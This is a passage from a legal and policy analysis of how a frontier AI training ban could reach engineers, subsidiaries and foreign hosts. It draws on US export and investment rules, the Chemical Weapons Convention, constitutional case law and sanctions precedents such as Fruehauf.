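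BIS narrowed the rule in October 2023. It wanted to keep American companies out of advanced Chinese chipmaking "while avoiding unintended impacts", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*. The rule now covers people who authorise a restricted shipment, deliver it or service the equipment, but not clerical staff who only arrange the transport or prepare the financial documents.

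The revision also exempted individual Americans who work for companies headquartered in the United States or a listed friendly country, unless a Chinese company owns a majority. An American employed by ASML no longer needs a licence under this part of the rule to service a machine at a Chinese plant, though Dutch export law may still forbid the job. The exemption would not cover freelance work by the same engineer for a Chinese equipment maker.

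A training ban could adopt this exemption for nationals who work for companies in other member states, because those states would have bans of their own. Extending it to every friendly country would be a mistake, because a close ally outside the agreement would be one of the most convenient places for a laboratory to move.

### Training models for Chinese companies

BIS applied the same rule to AI training on 13 May 2025, in a policy statement. BIS (2025) identified three activities that might need a licence when the training is for a company with headquarters in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo:

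- exporting advanced chips to a foreign data centre that will use them for the training;
- putting chips that are already abroad to that use;
- providing any support, service or employment, as a U.S. person, that may assist the training.

An exporter or U.S. person needs a licence only if they know that the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The customer's nationality alone is not enough. An American would not need a licence to train a model that recommends clothes for a Chinese retailer, but would need one to train a model that interprets satellite images for Chinese military intelligence. BIS would review that application under a presumption of denial.

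A general-purpose model falls somewhere between the two, because the same system can write advertising copy and analyse intercepted messages. Under the EAR, as under the FCPA, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability. The BIS statement was not a regulation, but Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused* argues that it and two companion documents "confer 'knowledge'" on exporters by warning them of the risk. That seems too strong for most cases, because BIS wrote only that access to advanced chips for training "has the potential to enable" military uses. An engineer could learn little from that about what a particular customer will do. A prosecutor would want more specific evidence, such as a contract with a military research institute.

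A ban based on FLOP would avoid this problem, because prosecutors would have to prove the size of the training run, not the customer's plans for the model. Hawley's bill would also avoid it by banning AI work in China whatever its purpose.

In its May 2025 statement, BIS also warned that it can put foreign companies on the Entity List for training models that could support these military uses, "even where no violation of the EAR occurs". Listing restricts a company's access to American technology. BIS does not need jurisdiction over the company to list it, because the United States is only refusing to trade. A member state could treat a foreign laboratory that hired the state's engineers in the same way.

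Americans who break the rules face heavier penalties. Huxiu's *美国芯片新规对东南亚数据中心投资的影响* (2026) gives the maximum civil penalty as $374,474 per violation or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is higher, and the maximum prison term as 20 years. BIS can also revoke a company's right to trade in anything the EAR covers, which Huxiu ranks as the most severe penalty. Losing that right would seriously threaten an AI laboratory, since nearly all of them depend on American chips.

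### Renting chips from abroad

Until November 2026, the export rules did little to stop a Chinese company that could not import American chips from using them in another country's data centre, for example by renting time on them in Malaysia. BIS had concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, as the law firm Wiley recounts in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*.

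Members of Congress tried to change this by statute. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would extend export controls to remote use of controlled chips. In June, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to the news agency IANS in *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Because reporting would be voluntary, a cloud company that wanted to keep a customer could choose not to report it.

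The administration acted under its existing power over chips. Since 19 November, anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips has needed a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or another embargoed country, or to those companies' subsidiaries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS set the limit for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. BIS adds together linked data centres that share work, so an operator cannot avoid the limit simply by splitting a customer's computing among them.

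An Nvidia H100 chip has a score of about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. If those chips ran at 40 per cent of their peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic, a training run of 10^25 FLOP would take a little over a year. The economist Garcia Herrero (2026), in *ASEAN data center boom hit by US chip controls*, describes the limit as low enough to cover almost any AI data centre. It is low compared with the clusters used for frontier training, which typically run many thousands of chips for a few months. But if the limit were near the size of those clusters, a customer could stay under it by training on a smaller cluster for longer.

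The rule applies regardless of nationality. A Malaysian operator with no American owners or staff may need a licence because its chips remain subject to American law. If it bought the chips for a local bank and later gave a Chinese company access above the limit, the change of use could be a transfer that requires a licence. Operators already serving such customers have 90 days to get a licence or, in the rule's words, "face future export restrictions".

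Chip controls would extend a training ban to foreign subsidiaries and foreign engineers, which section 744.6 does not cover, but only where the chips contain or depend on American technology. Their legal basis is more open to dispute than nationality. A host state can accept that American law binds an American engineer and still deny that it governs a chip after a Malaysian company has bought it. Morrison Foerster also describes some of BIS's assertions about the legality of earlier rentals as "contestable".

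The host states have mostly not opposed the rule. Singapore was assessing its effects, Garekar reported in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (2026). Malaysia told data centres to comply, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), and Huxiu reports that the country is considering a law requiring disclosure of data centre operators and chip imports. Indonesia has promised to carry out the rule. These governments want more American chips, and the Bureau of Industry and Security has threatened countries that tolerate evasion with tighter chip controls and import restrictions. A non-member state that already had enough chips for a training run, or could buy Chinese ones, would have less reason to cooperate.

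The November rule would do little to stop an American laboratory from leaving. It requires a licence for all advanced chips sent to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, but exempts chips for companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent, as long as the exporter files reports. An American laboratory's Brazilian subsidiary could therefore import chips more easily than a Brazilian rival. The rule also formally removed a control on exporting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. BIS published that control in January 2025, and it would have required licences to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Companies were due to start complying that May, but BIS announced the same month that it would not enforce the control. A training ban would need to reverse the exemption and restore something like the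 control on weights, or a laboratory could take both its chips and its latest model abroad.

### Making the parent responsible

The Treasury's outbound investment rule (31 CFR Part 850) addresses subsidiaries more directly than section 744.6. It is based on an executive order of August 2023 and took effect on 2 January 2025. It restricts U.S. persons' investments in companies connected with China, including Hong Kong and Macau, that work on advanced chips, quantum technology or AI. These investments include share purchases, some loans, joint ventures and new operations in China.

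For AI, a deal's treatment depends partly on how much computation went into the Chinese company's system:

| Computation used in training | Treatment of the investment |
|---|---|
| More than 10^23 operations | The investor must notify the Treasury |
| More than 10^24, mainly on biological sequence data | Prohibited |
| More than 10^25, on any data | Prohibited |

The rule also depends on the AI system's intended use. It prohibits investment in a company that develops AI exclusively for military purposes or mass surveillance, whatever the system's size, and requires notification for some smaller systems meant for cybersecurity or robots.

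A foreign subsidiary is not a U.S. person under the rule, but it is a "controlled foreign entity" if an American parent holds more than half of its voting shares or board votes. The parent must take "all reasonable steps to prohibit and prevent" any deal by the subsidiary that would be illegal for a U.S. person, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Rule*. In judging those steps, the Treasury considers whether the parent has a compliance agreement with the subsidiary, uses its voting rights and trains the staff. It also considers whether there are documented internal controls and whether they are tested or audited, according to CustomsMobile (2024), which reprints federal regulations.

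Part 850's duty to take reasonable steps resembles the "adequate procedures" defence in the British Bribery Act. But a British company must prove its defence after someone has paid a bribe, whereas under Part 850 the failure to take reasonable steps is itself the violation. Part 850's approach would suit a host state better than Hawley's, because the order goes to the American parent and the foreign company is never the offender.

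Under another provision, which applies to individuals, a U.S. person may not "knowingly direct" a foreign company's deal that they know would be illegal for a U.S. person. The provision covers anyone who orders or approves the deal using their authority to make the company's decisions or take a substantial part in them. An American director of a Japanese fund, for example, could not vote for such a deal. The director can comply by staying out of the negotiations, the drafting and the vote, and the fund's Japanese directors may then approve the investment.

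### A model 8 per cent over the limit

Suppose a Californian company holds 60 per cent of the votes in a Singapore company, which plans to pay $40 million for a tenth of a start-up in Shanghai. The start-up has trained a language model with 120 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common rule of thumb for an ordinary language model is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token:

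6 × (1.2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.08 × 10^25 operations

That is 8 per cent above the limit. The deal would be illegal for a U.S. person, so the Californian parent must take all reasonable steps to stop it. For example, it could instruct its appointees on the Singapore board to vote against the purchase, or refuse to fund it. An American chief executive in Singapore who approved the purchase, knowing the figures, would personally break the rule.

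If the start-up had used 13 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.36 × 10^24 and the deal could go ahead. The parent would then have to notify the Treasury within 30 days of completion, because CustomsMobile's *Notification of actions of a controlled foreign entity* (2024) makes it responsible for reporting its subsidiary's deals. A difference of two trillion tokens therefore decides whether the investment is prohibited or reportable, and the start-up may never have published its token count. Investors are expected to make reasonable inquiries, which is part of how the rule deals with this problem. A parent that asked for the training records and got a false answer would be in a far better position than one that did not ask.

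If the Californian company held only 45 per cent of the Singapore company and had no other control over it, it would have no duty over the Singapore company's decision, but its own executives still could not direct the purchase.

The parent could also do everything the Treasury expected and still fail to stop the purchase. If the Singapore managers hid it from the parent, the start-up would get its $40 million, yet the parent might have broken no rule and the Singapore company would have broken none either. If the parent had ignored the deal, its maximum civil penalty would be twice the transaction's value, or $80 million.

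A training ban could replace "transaction" with "training run" in these provisions, but the parent would need different controls. A share purchase normally goes through lawyers and a board vote, whereas a subsidiary's engineers can start a training run on chips they already have and extend it past the threshold without signing anything. The parent would have to measure chip use, limit who could start large jobs and be able to cut off access. These controls should be required before a run begins because training, unlike a $40 million share purchase, cannot be reversed.

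### The COINS Act

Part 850 was originally based on emergency powers that a later president could have stopped using. On 18 December 2025 Congress gave the programme its own statute, the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act (COINS Act), as part of the annual defence bill. Once the Treasury implements the Act, the programme will extend to Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and, while the Maduro regime remains in power, Venezuela. It will also cover more technologies, according to Orrick's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Treasury Oversight of U.S. Outbound Investments* (2025).

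The Treasury has 450 days, until 13 March 2027, to issue new rules under the act, and the existing ones remain in force until then, according to Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules*. The clause quoted in Covington's *FY26 NDAA Outbound Investment Provisions Overview* (2025) requires public notice and comment and allows the Treasury to amend or replace parts of the current text, so the 10^25 threshold could change. The Treasury must also set up a process for investors to ask in confidence whether a deal would be prohibited, Latham & Watkins report. A similar service under a training ban would help a laboratory that was unsure whether its planned run counted as frontier training.

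The US investment rules began with an executive order in August 2023, and Congress followed with a statute in December 2025. A government in a hurry might begin a training ban the same way. But the emergency statute that the Treasury relied on is aimed at dealings in which foreigners have an interest, and it exempts "informational materials", which lawyers for an AI laboratory would try to extend to code and model weights. A ban that began with an executive order would therefore be easier to challenge in court than one that began with an act of Congress.

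### Caution, replacement and few cases

Both regimes seem to work mainly by making companies cautious. ASML's first instruction in 2022 covered every customer in China, although the rule concerned only advanced plants. Lenders have reacted similarly to the November 2026 rule on remote access. Faisal (2026), in *US Chip Curbs Freeze Billions in Asian Data Centre Loans*, relays a Bloomberg report that banks and funds have slowed or paused financing for data centres that serve large Chinese companies. Within a week of the rule taking effect, four loans totalling $7.8 billion faced delays, extra reviews or missing lenders, though nobody had reported a cancelled deal.

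This caution would help enforce a training ban. Frontier training needs a lot of funding, and an international bank would probably avoid a project that might put its American business at risk, even if its lawyers thought the project legal. But the same caution would also hinder permitted work. A university in a non-member state might be unable to hire an American for a modest project because nobody wanted to calculate how close it came to the threshold.

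Caution among people bound by the rules also does not stop the work if others can do it. The rules do not bind Chinese engineers who work in China for Chinese companies, and Chinese equipment makers have grown quickly since 2022. Some Americans in the industry avoided the restrictions by changing nationality. Gerald Yin, founder of the equipment maker AMEC, became an American citizen while working in Silicon Valley, but the company's annual report for 2024 listed Yin as a Chinese national again.

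In August 2023, less than a year after the October rule, Huawei released a phone with an advanced processor made by the Chinese company SMIC. Withdrawing American staff was therefore not enough to stop a country with a large chip industry of its own. The restriction on Americans may still have had some effect, but it is hard to isolate because BIS restricted people and machines at the same time, and SMIC already had much of the necessary equipment and had been developing the process for years.

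AI engineers would probably be easier to replace than the people who maintain chipmaking machines. A service engineer from Lam brings access to the manufacturer's parts, software and repair history, which a local recruit would not have. DeepSeek, by contrast, built its models largely with researchers educated in China.

Public cases over support under section 744.6 are rare, and the Treasury rule is less than two years old. The large penalties have come from cases about goods. In February 2026 Applied Materials, an American equipment maker, agreed to pay about $252 million over unlicensed shipments to SMIC, many of them sent through its South Korean subsidiary. Prosecutors and regulators can trace a machine through invoices and customs records that advice given in person does not generate.

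The small number of cases could mean that most people obey or that the government seldom catches those who do not. The events of October 2022 suggest that most large companies, which have much to lose in the United States, obey. They provide much less evidence about individuals who have left the country, have no American employer and do not plan to return.

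## Laws that carry out treaties by binding nationals abroad

The United States decided on its own to apply its export and investment rules to Americans abroad. A treaty can oblige every member state to bind its own nationals in the same way. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, does this in one clause, and the negotiators of an AI treaty could copy most of it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's main prohibitions apply to governments. A member state may not make, acquire, keep or use chemical weapons, or help "anyone" do what the convention forbids. Article VII(1)(a) requires each state to forbid people and companies from doing these things on its territory or anywhere else under its jurisdiction, and to make the conduct a crime. Article VII(1)(c) requires the state to extend that criminal law to forbidden activity "undertaken anywhere by natural persons, possessing its nationality,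 in conformity with international law".

The word "anywhere" includes states that never joined the treaty. The duty in paragraph (c) to cover nationals abroad is also firmer than the one in the OECD Anti-Bribery Convention, which is conditional. MIRI's draft AI treaty refers only to an "entity within its jurisdiction", which leaves it unclear whether citizens who move abroad are covered. A clause like paragraph (c) would make clear that they are. A ban on helping "anyone" would also cover an engineer who assists a foreign company's training run, whom MIRI's draft might not cover.

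Natural persons are human beings, so paragraph (c) leaves out companies. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, likewise describes paragraph (c) as covering only natural persons in its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). It describes paragraph (a) as covering "natural and legal persons", which includes companies and other organisations. If a British company made a nerve agent at a branch in a non-member state, the convention would require Britain to have a law for punishing the British managers, but not one for punishing the company.

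Paragraph (c) omits companies partly because some countries, including Germany, do not recognise criminal guilt in companies, and states disagree about which companies count as their nationals. But in frontier training, the company owns or rents the chips and pays for the run. An AI treaty that copied paragraph (c) unchanged would let member states ignore the party with the most money. Negotiators could add companies and allow fines in place of criminal penalties, or borrow from the law of the sea convention, which also makes states responsible for seabed work by companies that their nationals effectively control.

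### Looser wording in other texts

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 likewise requires each party to prohibit "natural persons possessing its nationality" from carrying out a nuclear explosion anywhere. It doesn't expressly require criminal law, so a state might argue that a civil prohibition is enough. The treaty has never entered into force because several of the 44 states that must ratify it first, including the United States and China, have not done so.

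Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 requires each party to prohibit and prevent the development of biological weapons within its territory, "under its jurisdiction or under its control anywhere". The Convention does not mention nationals, which leaves the same uncertainty as MIRI's draft, and governments resolved it at their own pace. Britain's *Biological Weapons Act 1974* originally contained no clause on conduct abroad, so until 2001 a British scientist could probably have made a biological weapon abroad without breaking that Act. Parliament added a clause that year, after the attacks of 11 September, and it covers acts outside the country "only if they are done by a United Kingdom person".

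UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, binds nearly every state because members of the United Nations must carry out the Council's decisions. It requires states to adopt and enforce laws that forbid "any non-State actor" to make, acquire or transfer nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or to help others do so. It has no express clause on nationals abroad. The resolution defines a non-state actor as someone "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. If an AI resolution used the same definition, a laboratory could argue that a training permit from its host government exempted it from the ban.

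### An American law and a British one

The US Congress carried out the Chemical Weapons Convention in October 1998 with section 229 of title 18 of the U.S. Code. The section's prohibitions, reprinted in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Chemical Weapons* (2011), forbid any person knowingly to develop, produce, acquire, possess or use a chemical weapon, or to "assist or induce, in any way" someone else to do so. A separate subsection covers conduct outside the United States "committed by a national of the United States", and so rebuts the presumption against extraterritoriality.

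Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 applies its main offence to acts "in the United Kingdom or elsewhere". For acts abroad, it lists the people and organisations it binds.

| | 18 U.S.C. 229 | Chemical Weapons Act 1996, sections 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens abroad | Covered | Covered |
| Foreigners with permanent residence, while abroad | Not covered as residents | Not covered as residents |
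| Companies acting abroad | Not named | Covered if incorporated in the United Kingdom |
| Other foreigners abroad | Covered if the victim is an American or the target is US government property | Not covered |
| Maximum prison term | Any term of years, or life if someone dies | Life |

The American statute uses immigration law's definition of a national, which is a citizen or another person who owes permanent allegiance to the United States. A defence lawyer would argue that this does not describe a company. Prosecutors could still charge an American company with what it did at home, such as approving the money. A companion provision (GovInfo, 2009) also lets the president act without a criminal trial. After a hearing, the president can find that an American abroad has violated section 229 and then suspend or revoke that person's right to export from the United States.

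The British Act goes further than the convention requires by expressly covering companies. It identifies them by where they are incorporated, the main test in *Barcelona Traction*, so a British company's foreign subsidiary is outside the offence unless the subsidiary acts in Britain. Companies cannot avoid the offence simply by incorporating in Jersey or a British overseas territory. The *Chemical Weapons Act 1996 (Jersey) Order 1998* extended it to the conduct abroad of companies incorporated in Jersey, and *The Chemical Weapons (Overseas Territories) Order 2005* did the same for companies in the overseas territories. International businesses often incorporate in such places, as Petrofac did. A British training ban would need similar orders. Otherwise, a laboratory could move its registration there and remain free to train abroad.

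### How many states have passed such laws

By 31 July 2025, 132 of the convention's 193 parties had told the OPCW that their criminal law fully covered their nationals abroad, and nine more had reported partial coverage. Of the other 52 parties, 27 have no known legislation to carry out the convention, which leaves 25 that have a law but have not reported that it applies abroad. The number reporting full coverage rose by only ten in twelve years, from 122 in 2013.

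These figures may overstate the parties' compliance, because governments assess their own laws. Only 136 states answered the latest request for information, and the OPCW generally left the others' status unchanged. The figures also cover only laws, not enforcement, so a state that has never investigated anyone abroad counts the same as one that prosecutes.

Two thirds is a respectable result for a duty that many small countries without a chemical industry have little reason to fulfil quickly, but it would be a poor result for a training ban. A laboratory in a non-member state could recruit nationals of members that had not yet extended their law, and those recruits would break no law at home by joining. An AI treaty could reduce the problem by requiring states to pass the legislation before they receive any benefit of membership, such as access to the licensed developer's models.

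### The source of Congress's power

Unlike Britain's Parliament, which needs no written constitutional power to pass a law about Britons abroad, the US Congress has only the powers that the Constitution lists. An American court can therefore ask which listed power supports a statute, even when international law allows it. The relevant powers here are the power to "regulate Commerce with foreign Nations" and the power to pass laws that are "necessary and proper" for carrying out the federal government's other powers, including the power to make treaties.

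The leading case on treaties is *Missouri v. Holland* (1920). In 1913 Congress passed a law to protect migratory birds, and two federal trial courts held that it had no power to do so. In 1916 the United States made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, in which both sides promised to protect the birds, and in 1918 Congress passed a new law to carry it out. Missouri sued to stop Ray Holland, a federal game warden, from enforcing the new law, but the Supreme Court upheld it by seven votes to two. Justice Holmes wrote that if the treaty was valid, there could be "no dispute" about the statute. A treaty could therefore allow Congress to pass a law that it might otherwise have had no power to pass.

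The Supreme Court had a chance to reconsider *Holland* in *Bond v. United States* (2014), a prosecution under the chemical weapons statute. Carol Anne Bond, a Pennsylvania microbiologist, learned that her husband was the father of her friend's child. Over several months she spread toxic chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob, and the friend suffered a minor burn on her thumb. Federal prosecutors charged Bond under section 229, and she received six years in prison. All nine justices voted to reverse the conviction. Six held that Congress had not clearly meant a law about chemical warfare to cover a local assault, so they didn't need to decide whether *Holland* was right. Justices Scalia, Thomas and Alito would have held that the treaty could not give Congress power over what Bond had done.

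The majority's reading of section 229 would help few defendants under a training ban, because a run of 10^25 FLOP in a foreign data centre is not the kind of local matter that Pennsylvania would otherwise handle. The three separate opinions are a bigger threat to such a ban, because a future court could use them to limit *Holland* itself.

### Americans who abused children while living abroad

Federal courts have argued over the two powers most directly in cases about section 2423(c) of title 18, which punishes Americans who sexually abuse children in other countries. The original 2003 offence covered people who had travelled in foreign commerce. In 2013 Congress added those who "reside" abroad, partly because courts had doubted whether the travel clause covered Americans who had settled in another country. A ban on unlicensed AI training would face the same difficulty with an engineer who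 emigrates.

*United States v. Park* (D.C. Circuit, 2019) concerned Joseph Park, an American who had lived mostly outside the United States since the 1990s. Prosecutors charged him with abusing a child and producing abuse images while teaching English in Vietnam in 2015. The trial judge dismissed the case, holding that Congress had no power to punish the conduct under the treaty power, the commerce power or any general authority over citizens and foreign affairs.

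The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reinstated the charge, relying mainly on a 2000 UN protocol against the sale and sexual exploitation of children, which the United States ratified in 2002. The protocol requires its parties to criminalise certain conduct and provides that each "may" take jurisdiction over its own nationals. Park argued that this did not oblige the United States to punish conduct in another country. The court replied that the treaty set "a floor, not a ceiling", and that a statute need only be rationally related to carrying it out. A UN committee had also criticised the United States in 2008 and 2013 for not covering all offences by its nationals, so Congress had good reason to think the treaty called for more.

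The D.C. Circuit also relied on the commerce power. The Supreme Court has allowed Congress to regulate even home-grown cannabis, reasoning that exempting private use would undermine control of the whole market. The D.C. Circuit held that, by the same reasoning, Congress could punish abuse abroad even where no money changed hands. One of the three judges thought the treaty was enough and did not join this part of the opinion.

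In *United States v. Micky Rife* (2022), the Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Ohio, Michigan and Tennessee, upheld a conviction because of the treaty. Rife moved from Kentucky to Cambodia in 2012, taught at a school there, and years later abused two pupils. He confessed to federal agents after returning home and pleaded guilty, and the judge sentenced him to 252 months in prison. Nobody alleged that he had paid for anything. The court held that "commerce" in the Constitution originally meant trade and related transport, not manufacturing or farming. It declined to apply the broader modern test for commerce between American states to commerce with foreign countries.

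Rife travelled in foreign commerce when he flew to Cambodia, but in the Sixth Circuit's view that did not let Congress regulate everything he did afterwards, "from marrying a foreign national to consuming foie gras". The conviction survived only because the statute carried out the protocol and *Holland* was binding. The judges were plainly unhappy about this and warned that a treaty on climate change or infectious disease might let Congress regulate almost anything. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress’s Foreign Commerce Clause Power Questioned* (2022) observed that the opinion's language invited the Supreme Court to revisit the subject, but the Court declined to hear Rife's case.

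In *United States v. Clay* (2025), the Third Circuit heard the case of Corrigan Clay, who had abused his adopted daughter in Haiti. The majority held that either power was enough on its own. Clay had travelled to the United States several times a year and rented out a house there, which helped the court connect the offence to foreign commerce. Judge David Porter agreed with the result because of precedent but thought the commerce power stopped at other countries' borders. The majority answered that his view would make several established criminal laws unconstitutional, including the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act.

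*Blackmer* might offer a third route, since the Supreme Court there described the power to recall a citizen from abroad as "inherent in sovereignty". The government first raised this at oral argument in *Clay*, and the Third Circuit declined to consider it because neither side had briefed it.

### What follows for a training ban

If Congress passed a training ban without a treaty, Congress's power would be clearest over commercial work. An American who helped a foreign company train a model and sell access to it around the world would be engaged in economic activity, and most appeals courts would probably uphold the ban. The Sixth Circuit's reading is less favourable because training a model resembles manufacturing more than trade. Prosecutors could answer that renting a foreign data centre or selling the finished model is trade, at least when one party is in the United States. They would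 have little basis for applying the ban to an American engineer employed in a foreign government laboratory that sold nothing.

Congress could also rely on its powers over national defence. They seem a natural basis for banning dangerous systems, but none of these three appeals tested them.

The place of trial could matter, because under federal law a person accused of an offence committed wholly abroad normally stands trial in the district where officers arrest them or first bring them. The government could avoid the Sixth Circuit's ruling by flying the engineer to Virginia, but not if the engineer went home to Ohio and officers made the arrest there.

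With a treaty, all three courts would very likely uphold the ban for citizens abroad, including unpaid researchers. The treaty would need the consent of two thirds of the senators present. A joint statement by "a coalition of the willing" would not be enough, and *Holland* does not settle whether an agreement approved by ordinary majorities in both houses would be. The Third Circuit also listed limits on what a treaty can support. The statute remains subject to the Bill of Rights, so a researcher could still argue that a ban on sharing code violated freedom of speech. Congress also may not rely on a treaty that is only "tangentially related" to the statute. A clause on nationals, even an optional one like the protocol's, would help to show that the treaty and the statute are closely related.

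If Congress passed a ban before the United States joined a treaty, it would be wise to pass the ban again after ratification, as it did with its protections for migratory birds. A court might accept that the treaty had strengthened the older statute, but a defendant facing prison would have good reason to contest that. Even the new law could not punish training that was lawful when it took place.

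The constitutional risk is limited mostly to non-commercial work, though it would grow if the Supreme Court narrowed *Holland*. A treaty is worth having for other reasons, but the United States could forbid its citizens to train frontier models for foreign companies without waiting for one.

### The trader who supplied Iraq

The Dutch prosecution of businessman Frans van Anraat is the best-known case of a state trying its own national for supplying another state's chemical weapons, but it did not use a law passed under Article VII. Van Anraat sold Iraq more than 1,100 tonnes of thiodiglycol in the 1980s. The chemical is used in textile dyeing and ink, but it can also be converted into mustard gas in one step. Iraq used mustard gas against Iranians and against its own Kurdish population, including at Halabja in March 1988.

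Italian police arrested van Anraat in Milan in 1989 at the request of the United States, where some of the chemical had come from. After his release he fled to Iraq, which sheltered him for fourteen years. He returned to the Netherlands during the 2003 war, and Dutch police arrested him in December 2004.

A court in The Hague convicted him in 2005 of complicity in war crimes. The charge combined section 8 of the Dutch Wartime Offences Act of 1952, which made it a crime to violate the laws and customs of war, with the general rule on accomplices in the Dutch Criminal Code. The court acquitted him of complicity in genocide because prosecutors had not proved that he knew of any genocidal intent. It sentenced him to 15 years. The appeal court raised this to 17 years in 2007, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court took off six months because the proceedings had lasted too long.

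Van Anraat made his sales before the Netherlands had a law carrying out the Chemical Weapons Convention, so that law played no part in his conviction. Instead, prosecutors had to prove that Iraq had used the gas in war crimes and that van Anraat had known enough about where his chemical was going. If Iraq had stored the gas and never used it, the charge would have failed.

A state that relied on its general criminal law against an AI engineer would also have to wait for the model to hurt someone, and then connect the engineer to the harm. Section 229 and the British Act avoid this problem by punishing development and production, and a training ban would avoid it by punishing the training run. The case is still a useful precedent on one point, because the Netherlands punished a citizen for serving a foreign government's programme and that government's approval was no defence.

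### The host state that did not sign

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the main agreement on how treaties work, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. A treaty rule can also become custom that binds other states, but only after states have widely followed it as law. A new ban on frontier training would not have that history, and a state that wanted to host laboratories could object from the start.

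North Korea, for example, has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. If a British chemist made a nerve agent in Pyongyang for the North Korean government, Britain could prosecute because its own law covers the chemist. North Korea would have no duty under the convention to stop the work, hand over the chemist or send evidence. Resolution 1540 would add little, since the chemist could claim to be acting under the lawful authority of a state.

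American courts have not yet faced this situation in the section 2423(c) cases. In *Park*, the D.C. Circuit stressed that Vietnam had ratified the protocol and had not objected to the prosecution. It treated ratification as an invitation to the United States to apply its law to Americans there. A non-member host state would have given no such invitation and might protest. The engineer would probably still lose under *Blackmer*, but the court could not say that the host state had agreed to the rule.

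Under a treaty, an engineer who is safe in the host state would still risk arrest while on holiday or changing planes in any member state, as van Anraat did in Milan. Parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention must give one another legal assistance, and since each should have the same offence in its law, dual criminality should seldom block extradition between them. Members can also agree to withhold supplies from non-members. The OPCW expects each party to punish exports of certain listed chemicals to non-members unless there is an assurance that they are for permitted purposes, and an AI treaty could apply the same rule to chips.

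The Security Council could impose a duty on a host state that refused to join the treaty, because nearly every state has accepted the Council's authority. A resolution would need nine of the Council's fifteen votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. Any of those five could therefore block the resolution if it wanted to host frontier training.

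## Foreign subsidiaries under US sanctions, and the states that resisted

If a member state of an AI treaty orders a laboratory's foreign subsidiary to stop a training run, a host government outside the treaty can refuse to help enforce the order, and can also order the subsidiary to continue. The United States has caused conflicts of this kind since the 1950s by trying to stop American-owned companies in Canada and Europe from trading with its adversaries.

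### Two ways to bind a subsidiary

The US embargo on Cuba applies directly to foreign subsidiaries because its regulations bind every "person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Person subject to the jurisdiction of the United States* defines that term to include any company, "wherever organized or doing business", that American citizens, residents or companies own or control. An American-owned company in Hamburg therefore has the same duties under the embargo as one in the United States.

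The definition does not state how much ownership amounts to control. The embargo on China used the same wording. Corcoran's *The Trading with the Enemy Act* (1970) cites a report that, under that embargo, the Treasury might treat 40 per cent of the shares as enough if foreigners held the rest in small amounts. For years the Treasury softened the Cuba rule by licensing some sales by foreign subsidiaries. The Cuban Democracy Act of 1992 severely restricted those licences, according to *Comments Common to 515.559 and 515.533*, a commentary on the rules.

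The Iran rules instead place the civil penalty for a subsidiary's violation on the American parent. The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added them in December 2012 to carry out a statute passed that year (OFAC, *Iranian Transactions and Sanctions Regulations*, 2012). Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prohibitions on foreign entities owned or controlled by U.S. persons*, a foreign company that a U.S. person owns or controls may not "knowingly" do business with Iran that would be illegal for a U.S. person. The subsidiary does not itself become a U.S. person. Control includes holding half the shares or a majority of board seats, or otherwise directing the company's policies or personnel decisions.

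Two cases from February 2019 show the difference. OFAC imposed a $5.5 million penalty on AppliChem, a German chemical maker, for sales to Cuba that its managers had concealed from their American parent. Kollmorgen, a Virginia company, agreed to pay $13,381 because its Turkish subsidiary had serviced machines in Iran against Kollmorgen's instructions. OFAC kept the amount low because Kollmorgen had trained the staff, monitored them and reported what it found. OFAC also put the Turkish manager who had ordered the work on a sanctions list.

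The Iran rule is stricter than the Treasury's investment rule, under which a parent complies by taking "all reasonable steps". Kollmorgen took many such steps and still had to pay under the Iran rule. A training ban could adopt the Iran rule's standard to make parents watch their subsidiaries closely.

Even the United States seldom regulates foreign subsidiaries this broadly. Most US sanctions rest on a 1977 emergency-powers statute, and the Iran programme is the only one under that statute that applies most of its prohibitions to every American-controlled foreign company, according to the *OFAC Consolidated Note on 560.215 and 560.556*. Governments in Canada and Europe had objected strongly to earlier US attempts to regulate foreign subsidiaries.

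### Fruehauf and the trucks for China

In December 1964 Fruehauf-France agreed to supply trailer equipment to Berliet, France's largest truck maker. Its American parent, the Fruehauf Corporation, held two thirds of the shares and five of the eight board seats. The following month the US Treasury learned that Berliet meant to send the vehicles to China, which was under a total American embargo, and ordered the parent to have the contract suspended. According to Rizor (1989), in *Extraterritoriality of Export Controls*, the parent and its senior executives, some of whom sat on the French board, faced severe criminal penalties if they refused.

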